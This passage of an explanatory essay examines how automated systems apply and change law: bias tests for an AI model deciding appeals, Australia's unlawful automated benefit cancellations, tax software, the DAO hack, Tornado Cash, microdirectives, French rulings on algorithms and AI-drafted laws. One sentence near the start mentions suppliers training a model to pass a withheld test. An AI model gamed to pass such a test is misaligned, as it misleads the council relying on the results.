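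The council needs both kinds of copy. A program that never cancels a fine and a model that cancels every fine would both pass every comparison involving nationality, because their answers never change, but they would fail every comparison involving the bleeding passenger.

The council should also submit some identical files twice. If the answer changes in 9 of 100 pairs that differ only in nationality, and in 8 of 100 pairs that don't differ at all, most of the changes are probably random. But if 8 of the 9 changes went against the foreign driver, the council should still worry, since chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided against her only about 2 per cent of the time (10/512).

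A small test can also miss a real effect. If nationality changes no decision in 100 pairs, it could still change up to about 3 per cent of decisions, by the statistical rule of thumb that the upper limit is roughly 3/n. For a council with 10,000 appeals a year, that would be 300 people. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 pairs.

The council should next test whether the wording of a driver's letter changes the model's decision. It can settle on its own instructions to the model after trying several versions, but it can't control how drivers write. So it should give the model the same facts in a fluent letter, a clumsy one and one that another language model has polished. If the fluent letters succeed more often, the model is more lenient towards people who write well.

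Finally, several officials should decide the same appeals independently, each seeing only one copy of any case so they can't guess what is being tested. If nearly all of them would cancel the fine and the model wouldn't, the model has missed an exception. If the officials split evenly but the model always gives the same answer, it has settled a question of policy that the council should settle. Averaging the officials' answers would hide their disagreement, as the Thai examiners showed.

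*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test leading models. Councils could share a similar environment, since few could afford to write 3,000 pairs of appeals alone. Whoever runs it should withhold the test files from suppliers, who could otherwise train their next model to pass.

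## Changing the rule after the machine is running

A program that passes every test before it starts can still go wrong when a legislature amends the rule and nobody amends the program. This happened in Australia in April 2022, after Parliament replaced the word "must" with "may" in a section on cancelling unemployed people's payments. Officials now had to consider in each case whether cancelling was appropriate, but the software kept cancelling payments under the old rule for another 27 months.

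The section is part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018 to make job seekers meet "mutual obligations" such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, while another agency, Services Australia, reduces or cancels payments. Outside companies, called providers, set most of the obligations and record failures to meet them. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) by Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

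### From "must" to "may"

A job seeker who fails to meet an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether she is capable of meeting her obligations. If it decides she is, she enters the "Penalty Zone", where her first failure costs her one week's payment and her second costs two. After a third, she loses the payment, waits four weeks and has to apply again. In 2025 the usual rates of the main payment were between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight, below the $978 poverty line that researchers estimated for a single adult.

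Before the amendment, an official at Services Australia had to decide only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If she did, the official recorded that and the payment continued. Otherwise, the official recorded the failure and the software immediately cancelled the payment. This matched section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, under which the Secretary of DEWR, or an official using the Secretary's powers, "must" impose the penalty when there was no excuse.

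From 8 April 2022, the Secretary "may" cancel the payment. An official who rejected the person's excuse now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response in the circumstances. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. She may have no excuse for missing the appointment and still not deserve to lose four weeks' income.

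Under the old law, an official could either accept a person's excuse or reject it and cancel the payment. The new law also let the official reject the excuse and leave the payment alone. The software did not allow this, because recording a failure without an excuse triggered the cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials never considered whether to leave the payment alone after rejecting an excuse, so adding the option to the software would not have been enough.

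The agencies made 985 of these unlawful decisions, affecting 964 people. Some journalists misread the footnote mark after "964" as another digit and reported the figure as 9,642. After DEWR had decided to stop, another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different section, which DEWR didn't pause until September 2024.

### An amendment nobody planned to act on

DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had intended the amendment "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had not planned to change them.

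This argument has some support, because the explanatory memorandum also stated that processes were intended to stay the same. Officials already restored a cancelled payment if they accepted an excuse soon afterwards, and DEWR wanted the law to support that practice. But Parliament enacted the word "may", and Australia's Acts Interpretation Act provides that "may" in a statute gives a discretion. DEWR's own lawyers had worked on the amendment, so it can't claim to have been surprised by the word.

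The best evidence against DEWR's view comes from its own later review. DEWR decided to compensate a person only if officials, using the discretion lawfully, would not have cancelled that person's payments. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds of the 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the scheme, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Reviewers working after a scandal may be more generous than officials were in 2022, but even half that number would mean that the second question often changed the result.

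Services Australia nearly caught the problem a year before the amendment took effect. In April 2021 its staff read a draft of the bill, asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must", and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and not change them. It added that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work, and that the two agencies could look again if any appeared. The government introduced the bill a month later. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had concluded that there were no effects.

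DEWR's policy team and lawyers also misunderstood each other, though together they had all the information they needed to see the problem. The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers had never designed the new wording to support automated decisions, and they thought the policy team understood what the wording implied.

### Why the checks found nothing

DEWR tested its software before each release against "business rules", its own description of what the software should do. But nobody had changed the cancellation process in response to the amendment, so software that followed the old process would pass. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation didn't support, but they also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought they were unlikely to have found the fault.

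His office's general guidance recommends testing a system against the legislation whenever somebody modifies it, and monitoring it throughout its life. The testing advice would not have helped here, because nobody modified the software. An agency also needs to test the system when the law changes but the software doesn't.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement at the time and didn't brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling as soon as it heard of the risk, but he thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to stop. In his view, DEWR chose to put the risk on job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

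A rough calculation supports him. The agencies were making about 36 of these cancellations a month, and the compensation they had paid by December 2025 averaged about $1,445 a person. Stopping a month too early would therefore have cost the government around $52,000 in payments and removed whatever deterrence the penalty provided. Stopping late took four weeks' income from people who were already poor. If the cancellations were spread evenly, about 350 happened during the ten months DEWR spent consulting its advisers.

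### Repairing the system

The second report showed that First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those who had lost their payments, but only 16 per cent of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those who had lost payments had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. An official using the new discretion would have had to consider these circumstances.

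The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found the compensation process unfair. DEWR first decided from its own records whether a person had suffered a loss. If she disagreed, she had to supply more information, possibly about events three years earlier, and make a separate claim for further losses such as penalties on missed bills. DEWR's first letter didn't include the date of the cancellation.

Stopping the old rule was nearly as hard as introducing the new one. DEWR had to keep the cancellations paused manually. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that another failure could end their payments. DEWR didn't draw attention to the pause in its guidelines for providers until June.

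In its December 2025 budget update, the government announced $44 million to repair the framework, most of it for human decision-makers (The Point, 2026). In August 2026, Simon Duggan, the Secretary of DEWR, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that section 42AF(2) would stay paused until the necessary safeguards, including human involvement, were in place. He expected them to be in place in the first quarter of 2027. If he is right, the agencies will start applying the word "may" almost five years after Parliament enacted it.

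DEWR says two other powers came back on 26 October 2026. One lets it suspend payments to people who refuse work. The other lets it cancel the payments of people who don't meet a requirement to re-engage with employment services within four weeks. The second power affects far more people than section 42AF(2) did. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, put the number at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. The centre, which belongs to a group that advises DEWR on the framework, complained that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions.

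The centre later claimed, in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, that these cancellations could happen without human oversight. Duggan had promised system testing, better guidance for decision-makers and more safeguards before the powers resumed. Those promises don't show that a person considers every case, so the centre's claim needs checking against actual decisions.

The 2022 Act also required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility in employment services. The Act set no deadline. DEWR drafted a framework, but the Secretary deferred it after the Robodebt royal commission reported in 2023, so that it would fit the government's planned rules on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied, reasonably, that the Secretary could have made the framework and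 revised it later, and he thought its safeguards could have reduced the risk of the unlawful cancellations. DEWR consulted on another draft in September 2026 and aims for it to start in 2027, according to DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*.

The Ombudsman reported a further failure in January 2026, when he found that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services had not complied with child support law for six years. In a press release, *Ministers must answer why Social Services keep breaking the law* (2026), the Greens blamed a department that they said had learned nothing from Robodebt, and did not mention software. An agency can break the law for years without a computer causing it, so this case shouldn't count as a second example of outdated code.

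### Numbers, conditions and discretion

Inserting "may" into a statute is a small edit, but it requires a large change to an automated process. Other amendments to the same penalty would have been much easier to implement. The first two amendments in the rows below are invented, and the third is the one Parliament made.

| Amendment | What the agencies must change |
|---|---|
| The wait after cancellation falls from four weeks to three | A stored number, and the letters and guidance that mention it |
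| Nobody caring for a child under six loses her payment | The program, plus a reliable source of data on who cares for which children |
| An official may decide not to cancel | The program, plus an official with the time and information to decide, and a point in the process where she does so |

A change to a number in a rule can take effect within weeks. On 20 March 2020 the British government announced that Universal Credit would rise by £20 a week, and the higher rate began on 6 April. In October 2021 it announced that the benefit would fall by 55p, instead of 63p, for each extra pound earned, and the change took effect within a month.

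Software can still apply a numerical rule incorrectly. In April 2020 DEWR staff found that the software was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and a later policy change caused a second error with the same effect. The two errors affected 1,165 people. The fixes DEWR released in August and September 2023 caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In another fault, the program used the correct 28-day period but counted it from the wrong notice, so people had two fewer days to respond.

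When an amendment adds a condition, programming it may take less time than arranging the data it depends on. A rule about children under six needs a record of each child's age and of who looks after the child, and a decision about what happens when the record is missing or out of date. If another agency holds the data, the two agencies also have to agree on how to share it.

Most of the work of introducing a new discretion is outside the program. Services Australia needs officials who know what they are allowed to consider and have enough information about the job seeker to decide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers often recorded only minimal, generic background information about job seekers. An official who relied on it could have little idea whether a cancellation was appropriate. A program exercising the discretion would need the same information, and would also raise the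 legal problems of automating judgement.

### When old systems limit what lawmakers can do

In March 2020, when the US Congress was working on aid for people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic, some negotiators wanted to replace each worker's lost wages. But states pay unemployment benefits, and the Department of Labor warned that many of their computer systems were too old to calculate a separate supplement for each person. Congress instead added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit.

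Under that formula, a worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a state benefit of $250 received $850. One who had earned $1,500 and qualified for $500 received $1,100. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra (2020) estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more than their lost wages. Many Democrats were happy with a generous payment during an emergency, so the software wasn't the only reason for the formula. But the software made the more precise option look impossible. When Senate Republicans proposed that July to replace 70 per cent of wages, the states' own association estimated that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks to prepare.

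Britain had a similar problem in 2022. Benefits rose by 3.1 per cent that April, in line with inflation the previous September, but by then inflation had reached 9 per cent. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, said in May that the government could change the rates in many benefit systems only once a year, and admitted that this sounded like an excuse. It was partly true. The government had raised Universal Credit within weeks in 2020, but not most of the older benefits it was replacing, partly because changing their systems would have taken months. Claimants on the older benefits sued, and in 2022 the High Court ruled that the difference was lawful. In the end Sunak also used a flat sum instead of a calculation, paying £650 to each household on means-tested benefits, whatever its size.

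He could have raised Universal Credit alone, though he would have had to explain again why the others got nothing. Legislators often can't tell how much of such a claim is technical and how much is political, because the people who know the system work for the minister making the claim. They can at least ask which benefits the limit applies to and how long the last change took.

The Dutch tax authority separates changes to parameters from changes to structure when it assesses whether it can carry out a proposal. Its hardest recent case began in December 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled against a tax on savings and investments that assumed a return instead of measuring the actual one. The government planned a tax on actual returns for 2025 but postponed it in stages to 2028, partly because the tax authority and the banks needed time to build their systems. Ministers told the lower house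 that it would have to pass the bill by mid-March 2026 for the tax to start on 1 January 2028.

Until then, the government applied separate assumed returns to savings, debts and other assets. The tax authority could calculate these from data it already held. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that this was also unlawful for people whose actual returns were lower than the assumed ones. The approximation was easier to run, but after the ruling the state had to let people prove their actual returns.

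Automation therefore speeds up an amendment when the program already has the data it needs and only a figure changes. It slows down an amendment that needs new data, and it can block one that requires judgement if no staff remain to exercise it. The difficulty also depends on the direction of the change. Parliament's change from "must" to "may" meant hiring and training people, whereas the opposite change would have let the agencies remove a step and leave the rest to the software. Legislators who automate a rule assuming they can restore judgement later are underestimating the work involved.

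### How to amend a rule that software applies

While an amendment is still a draft, somebody should trace the clause to everything that puts it into effect. For section 42AF(2), that meant the cancellation program, the screen where officials recorded failures, the warning letters, and the guidance for officials and providers. An agency that keeps a register of these links can look up the answer to a question like the one Services Australia asked in April 2021. DEWR and Services Australia have since agreed on a protocol for their roles in preparing legislation, and DEWR says it is mapping and testing every decision process that might affect a person's payment.

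The agency then needs test cases with answers that lawyers have worked out from the new text. Some answers should stay the same. A man who missed an appointment because he was in hospital still has a reasonable excuse after the amendment. Other answers should be able to change, such as the one for the woman who arrives in the afternoon. In 2022, a few minutes of testing would have shown that the old software couldn't record a decision that she had no excuse but should keep her payment.

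The amendment also needs a start date that allows time for this work. The legislation should specify which version applies to a failure that happened before that date but reaches an official later, and the program may have to run both versions for a while. Letting the agency choose the date is risky, as the unmade protections framework shows. Parliament can avoid that risk by setting a final date and requiring officials to apply the new law by hand if the software isn't ready.

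Whether a manual fallback is practical depends mostly on the number of cases. At about 36 cancellations a month, an official who spent an hour on each would have needed roughly one working week a month, so automating that step saved the government almost nothing. The power that DEWR restored in October 2026 involves 80,000 cancellations a year. Spending an hour on each would take nearly 50 full-time staff, whom the agency would need to have trained before the software failed. If it can't afford them, it can delay the penalties until it has repaired the program.

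Finally, the agency has to decide in advance who can stop the system and on what grounds. For penalties like these, written legal advice that the program is probably operating unlawfully should be enough to stop it, even if the advice is a draft. Officials can then argue about the details while people keep their income. They should also stop the letters and check whether other sections of the law produce the same result, as happened with the 45 later cancellations. But if a program pays benefits and its code departs from the law, the agency should keep paying while it corrects the amounts, because switching the program off would leave people with nothing.

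## Deciding who may change what the machine applies

The Australian agencies that misapplied the word "may" ran the software themselves, so they could stop it. An authority that relies on somebody else's software may not notice a change in what the machine applies, or may be unable to reverse it.

### When the maker decides

Millions of Americans work out their taxes with TurboTax, a program sold by Intuit. In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* (2019), the legal scholar Susan Morse argues that such programs are moving legal disputes away from individuals. The tax authority audits perhaps two returns in a hundred, so most doubtful claims go unchallenged. But when one program prepares millions of returns, it applies the same answer to a doubtful question for all its users, and the government can correct all their returns by dealing with one company. Morse writes that officials who find an error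 in TurboTax reportedly already take it up with Intuit, which may warn its customers, pay for amended returns and even cover the extra tax.

A software setting can deprive workers of a large sum in total even when none of them has much reason to sue. American employers may round working time to the nearest quarter of an hour, provided this doesn't underpay people overall. If a company punishes lateness, its staff are sometimes early and never late, so rounding always favours the company. Morse supposes that 40 million workers earning $10 an hour each lose six minutes' pay a day to timekeeping software. That is $1 a day, or about $200 a year, for each worker, and $8 billion a year for all of them. The 40 million is an assumption, so the total only illustrates how large the loss could be.

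She proposes making the software's maker liable for legal errors, whether or not it was at fault, with damages multiplied to cover every user affected. The maker would conduct the dispute on its users' behalf, and the result would bind them. The maker would pass the cost on, so a program that took risky legal positions would cost more than a cautious one.

American tax law currently does almost the opposite. The taxpayer signs the return and remains liable for it, and the Tax Court has repeatedly refused to excuse mistakes that people blamed on TurboTax. She is therefore responsible for a rule that Intuit can read and change but she cannot, and Intuit owes her only what its guarantee promises.

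Tesla's driving software is a good example of this pattern. From October 2020, a test version let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected nobody nearby, although the law required a full stop. A police officer could have ticketed one driver at a time, but after the federal road-safety regulator met Tesla twice in January 2022, the company disabled the feature in nearly 54,000 cars with a software update. Tesla had changed the applied rule without a legislature, and the best argument for Morse's approach is that the regulator got the official rule restored within weeks.

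Its weakness is that either party may defer too much to the other. Morse worries that makers will capture the government, for instance by persuading it to presume that self-driving cars obey speed limits. She also worries about the reverse, that engineers who want to please a regulator might stop their cars from ever turning right at a red light, which would prevent drivers from making a turn the law allows.

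The history of tax software supports the first worry, because a government that doesn't run its own filing program has to negotiate over someone else's. In 2002 the tax authority promised not to build an online filing service if the industry offered free versions to people on lower incomes. It dropped the promise in 2019, launched Direct File in 2024 and withdrew it before the 2026 filing season. Intuit had lobbied against government filing for years.

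Morse also fears that the law will develop more slowly. Edith Windsor's wife died in 2009, and because federal law did not recognise their marriage, the estate owed $363,053 in tax. Windsor paid, claimed a refund as a surviving spouse and won in the Supreme Court in 2013. Morse asks whether she could have brought the case if the software's maker had controlled the dispute. That danger comes more from the liability scheme than from the software. A taxpayer can file the return the program produces and then dispute it in court, as long as the law doesn't treat a settlement between the company and the government as the end of her claim. Morse wants people outside the relationship between the company and the government to be able to challenge its results. Exempting constitutional claims and refund claims would largely allow this, but would sacrifice some of the efficiency she wants.

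### When nobody may change the code

Some programmers try to avoid dependence on any maker by giving up control of the program. An immutable smart contract is a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, and nobody has the authority to change it. Anyone can read it, which makes it more open than TurboTax, but a mistake in it is permanent unless people find a way around the program.

In 2016, investors put about $150 million into the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description of it. On 17 June, somebody began emptying the fund. A member could leave by calling a function named "split", which paid out her share and only then reduced her recorded balance. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, explained the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker's program called the function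 again before the first call had finished. The program therefore collected the same share many times in a single transaction. The fund lost roughly $60 million, according to Fortune (2026).

Whether this was theft depended on which rule counted. The code allowed every withdrawal, but practically every investor would have said that a member could take her share only once.

The victims also had time to respond, because the code kept money taken out through "split" in a new fund for about 27 days. According to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*, friendly hackers used the same flaw to take about 8.1 million ether before the attacker could, leaving the attacker with about 3.6 million. Developers then proposed that the computers maintaining Ethereum refuse the attacker's transactions, but dropped the plan after finding that it would let anyone clog the network cheaply.

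That left a hard fork, a change to the software that all those computers run. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), written for the Ethereum Foundation, said that no single body, including the foundation, could make the decision. The developers used an online vote to set the default in the most popular version of the software. Votes were weighted by the amount of ether each voter held. Osterrieder (2025) reports that 87 per cent voted in favour on a turnout of 5.5 per cent, so the holders of less than 5 per cent of all ether (0.87 × 5.5) had voted for the change.

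On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the rescuers' accounts into a contract that repaid investors. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85 per cent of the miners, who ran the computers that added transactions to the ledger, followed it. The rescuers had held about two thirds of the ether, and other people's transactions from the previous month were not reversed, although Fortune (2016) described the fork as a rollback that took 12 million ether from the hackers.

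People changed the record of who owned what by altering the software underneath the DAO, leaving the DAO's own code as it was. This had always been possible for anyone who could persuade enough operators to install new software. So "immutable" meant that only a large enough group, and no single person, could change the outcome.

The fork split Ethereum in two. Some operators kept running the old software, and their version became known as Ethereum Classic. Its supporters issued a declaration of independence defending a ledger free from interference. Everybody who had owned ether now owned two currencies. The attacker kept the money on the old chain. For a while, a payment made on one chain could be copied onto the other, and some exchanges lost a lot of money as a result. Buterin wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation was putting its resources behind the new chain,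 citing the vote and the number of projects that had moved. Ethereum's supporters could no longer promise users that nobody would ever reverse a valid transaction.

People cannot always reverse what the machine has done. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a shared program and froze about 514,000 ether in other people's wallets. A proposal to restore the program lost a vote the next year and was never adopted. When hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, Ethereum developers rejected calls for another reversal, partly because the money had immediately started moving through other contracts, so undoing the theft would also have undone many strangers' transactions. The DAO's investors were lucky that the stolen money did not move for a month, and that they made up a large part of a small community.

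### Tornado Cash and the people around the code

In the case of Tornado Cash, a government, rather than the users, wanted to change the outcome. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides where money came from. A user deposits, for example, 100 ether in a pool with other people's deposits of the same size, receives a password and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. The developers could update the pools until 2020, when they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

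North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett (2024), who wrote the opinion, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner must have at least some control over it and be able to keep others out. He concluded that the pools aren't property, because nobody can keep anyone out of them, and that the Treasury therefore had no power to sanction them. He added that the pools had kept running while the sanctions were in place, and that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

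The sanctions did affect the people around the code. GitHub took down the project's pages, and for a time in late 2022 more than 70 per cent of new blocks on Ethereum came through intermediaries that left out transactions involving sanctioned addresses. The filtering delayed these transactions but did not stop them, because the remaining blocks still included them.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the following month a district judge barred it from reimposing the same sanctions. Prosecutors have also pursued the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison in 2024 for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District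 of New York's *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. A retrial on those charges is due to begin on 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). As of late August 2026, the judge had not decided Storm's request for an acquittal.

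The prosecutors' case against Storm depends on what he kept doing after 2020. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the judge asked at a hearing in April 2026 whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. In written arguments, prosecutors stressed that Storm had deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. So giving up control of the pools may protect them from sanctions without protecting a developer who keeps running the rest of the service.

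The law now gives developers reasons both to keep and to give up the power to change smart contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points to legislation requiring organisations like the DAO to use contracts that people can upgrade or amend. Developers usually arrange this with a proxy, a fixed address that forwards each request to whichever program somebody last selected. But whoever can select the program arguably controls it, which under Willett's reasoning may make it property that the Treasury can sanction. A group that fears sanctions therefore has a reason to give up that power permanently. In the European Union, the Data Act requires a way to stop or interrupt smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, though the Commission's Digital Omnibus would repeal that requirement.

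There are also legitimate reasons to make code that no one can change. In May 2023 an attacker tricked the holders of Tornado Cash's voting tokens into approving a proposal with hidden code, and gained control of everything the holders could still change. They could not change the pools, so users' deposits were safe. Designers have to weigh that protection against the DAO's experience, in which someone reading the code found the flaw before its owners had fixed it. One compromise is to let a named group change the code only after a public delay of several weeks, so that users can read the change and withdraw their money first.

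### When the machine writes the instructions

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, describe an arrangement in which the text of a law never needs changing because the machine keeps changing what the law requires. They predict that legislatures will enact goals and that machines will translate each goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands. When somebody faces a legal choice, the machine will select the command that fits, which they call a microdirective, and send it to that person.

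Speed limits are one example. Under a microdirective, the machine sets the limit based on the weather, the traffic and even the driver's experience, and the number appears on her dashboard. This limit is as clear as a rule but, like a standard, fits the circumstances.

A small model shows how this could work. Suppose the legislature's goal is to minimise the combined cost of delay and crashes. At speed v, each kilometre takes 1/v hours, so the delay costs T/v, where T is the value of an hour. Research on speed suggests that deaths rise with roughly the fourth power of speed, so let the cost of crashes be R × v⁴, where R depends on the conditions. The total is lowest when

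v⁵ = T / (4R)

If the formula gives 50 km/h in normal conditions, it gives the following elsewhere:

| Conditions | R compared with normal | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 1 | 50 km/h |
| Steady rain | 2 | 44 km/h |
| Empty, dry road at four in the morning | 1/4 | 66 km/h |
| Fog outside a school | 8 | 33 km/h |

The driver doing 56 before dawn is now within the limit, and the one doing 48 in the fog is breaking it. This is an improvement, and it addresses part of the worry that machines enforce rules too strictly, because the rule now includes leniency that used to depend on a police officer.

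The formula also involves a political decision about T, the value placed on drivers' time. Halving T lowers the normal limit from 50 to 44, the same effect as doubling the danger. A driver who sees 44 on a dry day can't tell whether the road has become more dangerous or somebody has decided that her time matters less. A statutory instruction to "minimise the cost of delay and crashes" doesn't set T, so an engineer will set it unless the legislature does.

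R raises a different problem because the machine estimates it from experience. Suppose a street becomes so frightening that people stop walking there. Fewer pedestrians get hit, so the estimated risk falls and the machine raises the speed limit, which keeps pedestrians away. Each update follows the data, but together they give the street to cars without the council ever deciding to do so.

Critics object that nobody could know such law. *Complying with Microdirectives* (2023) describes a hypothetical system so complex that nobody can explain its reasoning, yet it records every instruction people ignore as evidence for the prosecution. The objection is too strong in the case of a driver at the wheel, who knows her current speed limit better than anyone does under a duty to drive reasonably. But she can't know next month's limit or her neighbour's, so she can't tell whether the machine treats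 her and her neighbour alike.

She may also struggle to prove afterwards what the instruction was. England's motorways already have speed limits that change with the traffic, and roadside signs display them to everyone. In December 2025 the body that runs those roads disclosed that some cameras and signs had been out of sync by about ten seconds, and that the cameras had wrongly caught drivers about 2,650 times since 2021. If an instruction appears only on a private dashboard, the prosecutor might hold the only record of it.

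Debate is harder because there is no common text to argue about. If Mill Road has a speed limit of 50, people who think that is too fast can petition the council for 40. Under microdirectives, Mill Road has no such limit, only millions of past instructions, most of them seen only by the recipient. Repeal is harder for the same reason. If the council withdraws one instruction, the machine will generate it again from the same goal and data. The council could still repeal the goal or change T, but either would affect every street at once. It could no longer correct one street without touching the rest, which is how councils usually change speed limits.

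A legislature could fix some of this by putting T in the statute, publishing the estimates of R for each street and letting councils cap the result. Traffic lights already issue commands that depend on the moment, and drivers accept them without knowing how the lights are programmed. But everybody at the junction sees the same light, and the only choice is between stopping and going. Casey and Niblett expect machines to issue such commands for far more complicated goals, where the weights would be much more controversial than the value of an hour's driving.

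### France's limit on rules that revise themselves

In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution, considered a law that allowed public authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators objected that some algorithms learn and revise their own rules, so an authority might not know what rule it had applied and would in effect have handed its power to make rules to the machine.

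The court upheld the law because it read the law as allowing only algorithms that apply rules and criteria that the responsible authority set in advance. That authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in terms she can follow, how the algorithm handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore can't be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions.

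The authority must also tell people that an algorithm made the decision. If secrecy prevents it from explaining how the algorithm works, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. Officials deciding an administrative appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone either. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

Under this ruling, a French authority may still train a model, check it and freeze it, then check each new version before using it. Commentators sometimes describe the ruling as a ban on machine learning in French administration, which overstates it. If French speeding fines were administrative decisions (they are criminal ones), a town could use the model above, but someone would have to approve each night's new estimates first. The court did not say how thorough validation must be. An official who approves 10,000 new limits every morning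 has validated them in form, but has probably looked at only a few.

Later law has kept the principle. Parliament wrote the duty to control an algorithm and its changes into France's data protection act, and since July 2020 an automated decision has been void if the authority fails to disclose how it was made. *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2020) describes a students' union's challenge to the secrecy of the algorithms that universities used to sort applications. The court let universities keep the details confidential but required each to publish its criteria afterwards and report how far it had used algorithms. When the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) reviewed automated video surveillance for the Paris Olympics, it listed the 2018 decision among its precedents and approved the scheme partly because people would stay in control of the software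 and any changes to it.

The EU's AI Act is more permissive towards high-risk systems that keep learning. Once its provisions on these systems apply, a provider will be able to describe expected changes at the system's first assessment, and changes within that description won't require a new one. Approving a range of future rules is more practical than approving each one when a system updates daily, but it gives the public less to object to on any particular day.

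### When a machine drafts and people adopt

A legislature can also have a machine draft a law and then vote on it. This looks like the safest arrangement, because the result is an ordinary public document that the legislature can amend or repeal. The protection depends on whether anyone reads the draft properly before it is adopted.

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law to stop the city charging people to replace stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that he submitted the draft to his 35 colleagues without altering it or telling them where it came from. They passed it unanimously in October, and it took effect on 23 November. He then revealed that ChatGPT had written it, and said the council would not have voted on it if he had told them earlier. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent.

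Rosário chose the aim of the law, and the councillors could read the bill like any other. But the machine contributed policy as well as wording. According to The Washington Post, it added a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter and excused the owner from paying for water if the city missed the deadline. Those were choices about public money, and only Rosário knew that no human had made them. He avoided scrutiny by concealing this, which mattered more than any lasting loss of control because the council could repeal the law at any meeting.

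In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to link federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services. The Financial Times reported that AI would help draft new laws and regularly suggest amendments, and that the government expected to make law 70 per cent faster. That target does not establish how long anyone will spend checking a draft. Under the plan, people still decide what to adopt, but they work in a system with few independent checks. The Federal National Council, which examines federal bills, is advisory, and only half its members are elected. A machine that monitors the effects of every law and proposes the amendments would also determine much of what the government considers, even if ministers rejected many of its suggestions.

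In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was using Google's Gemini models to write regulations. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the drafting. The department aimed to have a draft ready for White House review within 30 days, and had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. Its general counsel told staff that rules only needed to be "good enough". In one demonstration, the model produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but apparently lacked the text that would become law, a mistake any careful reader would catch.

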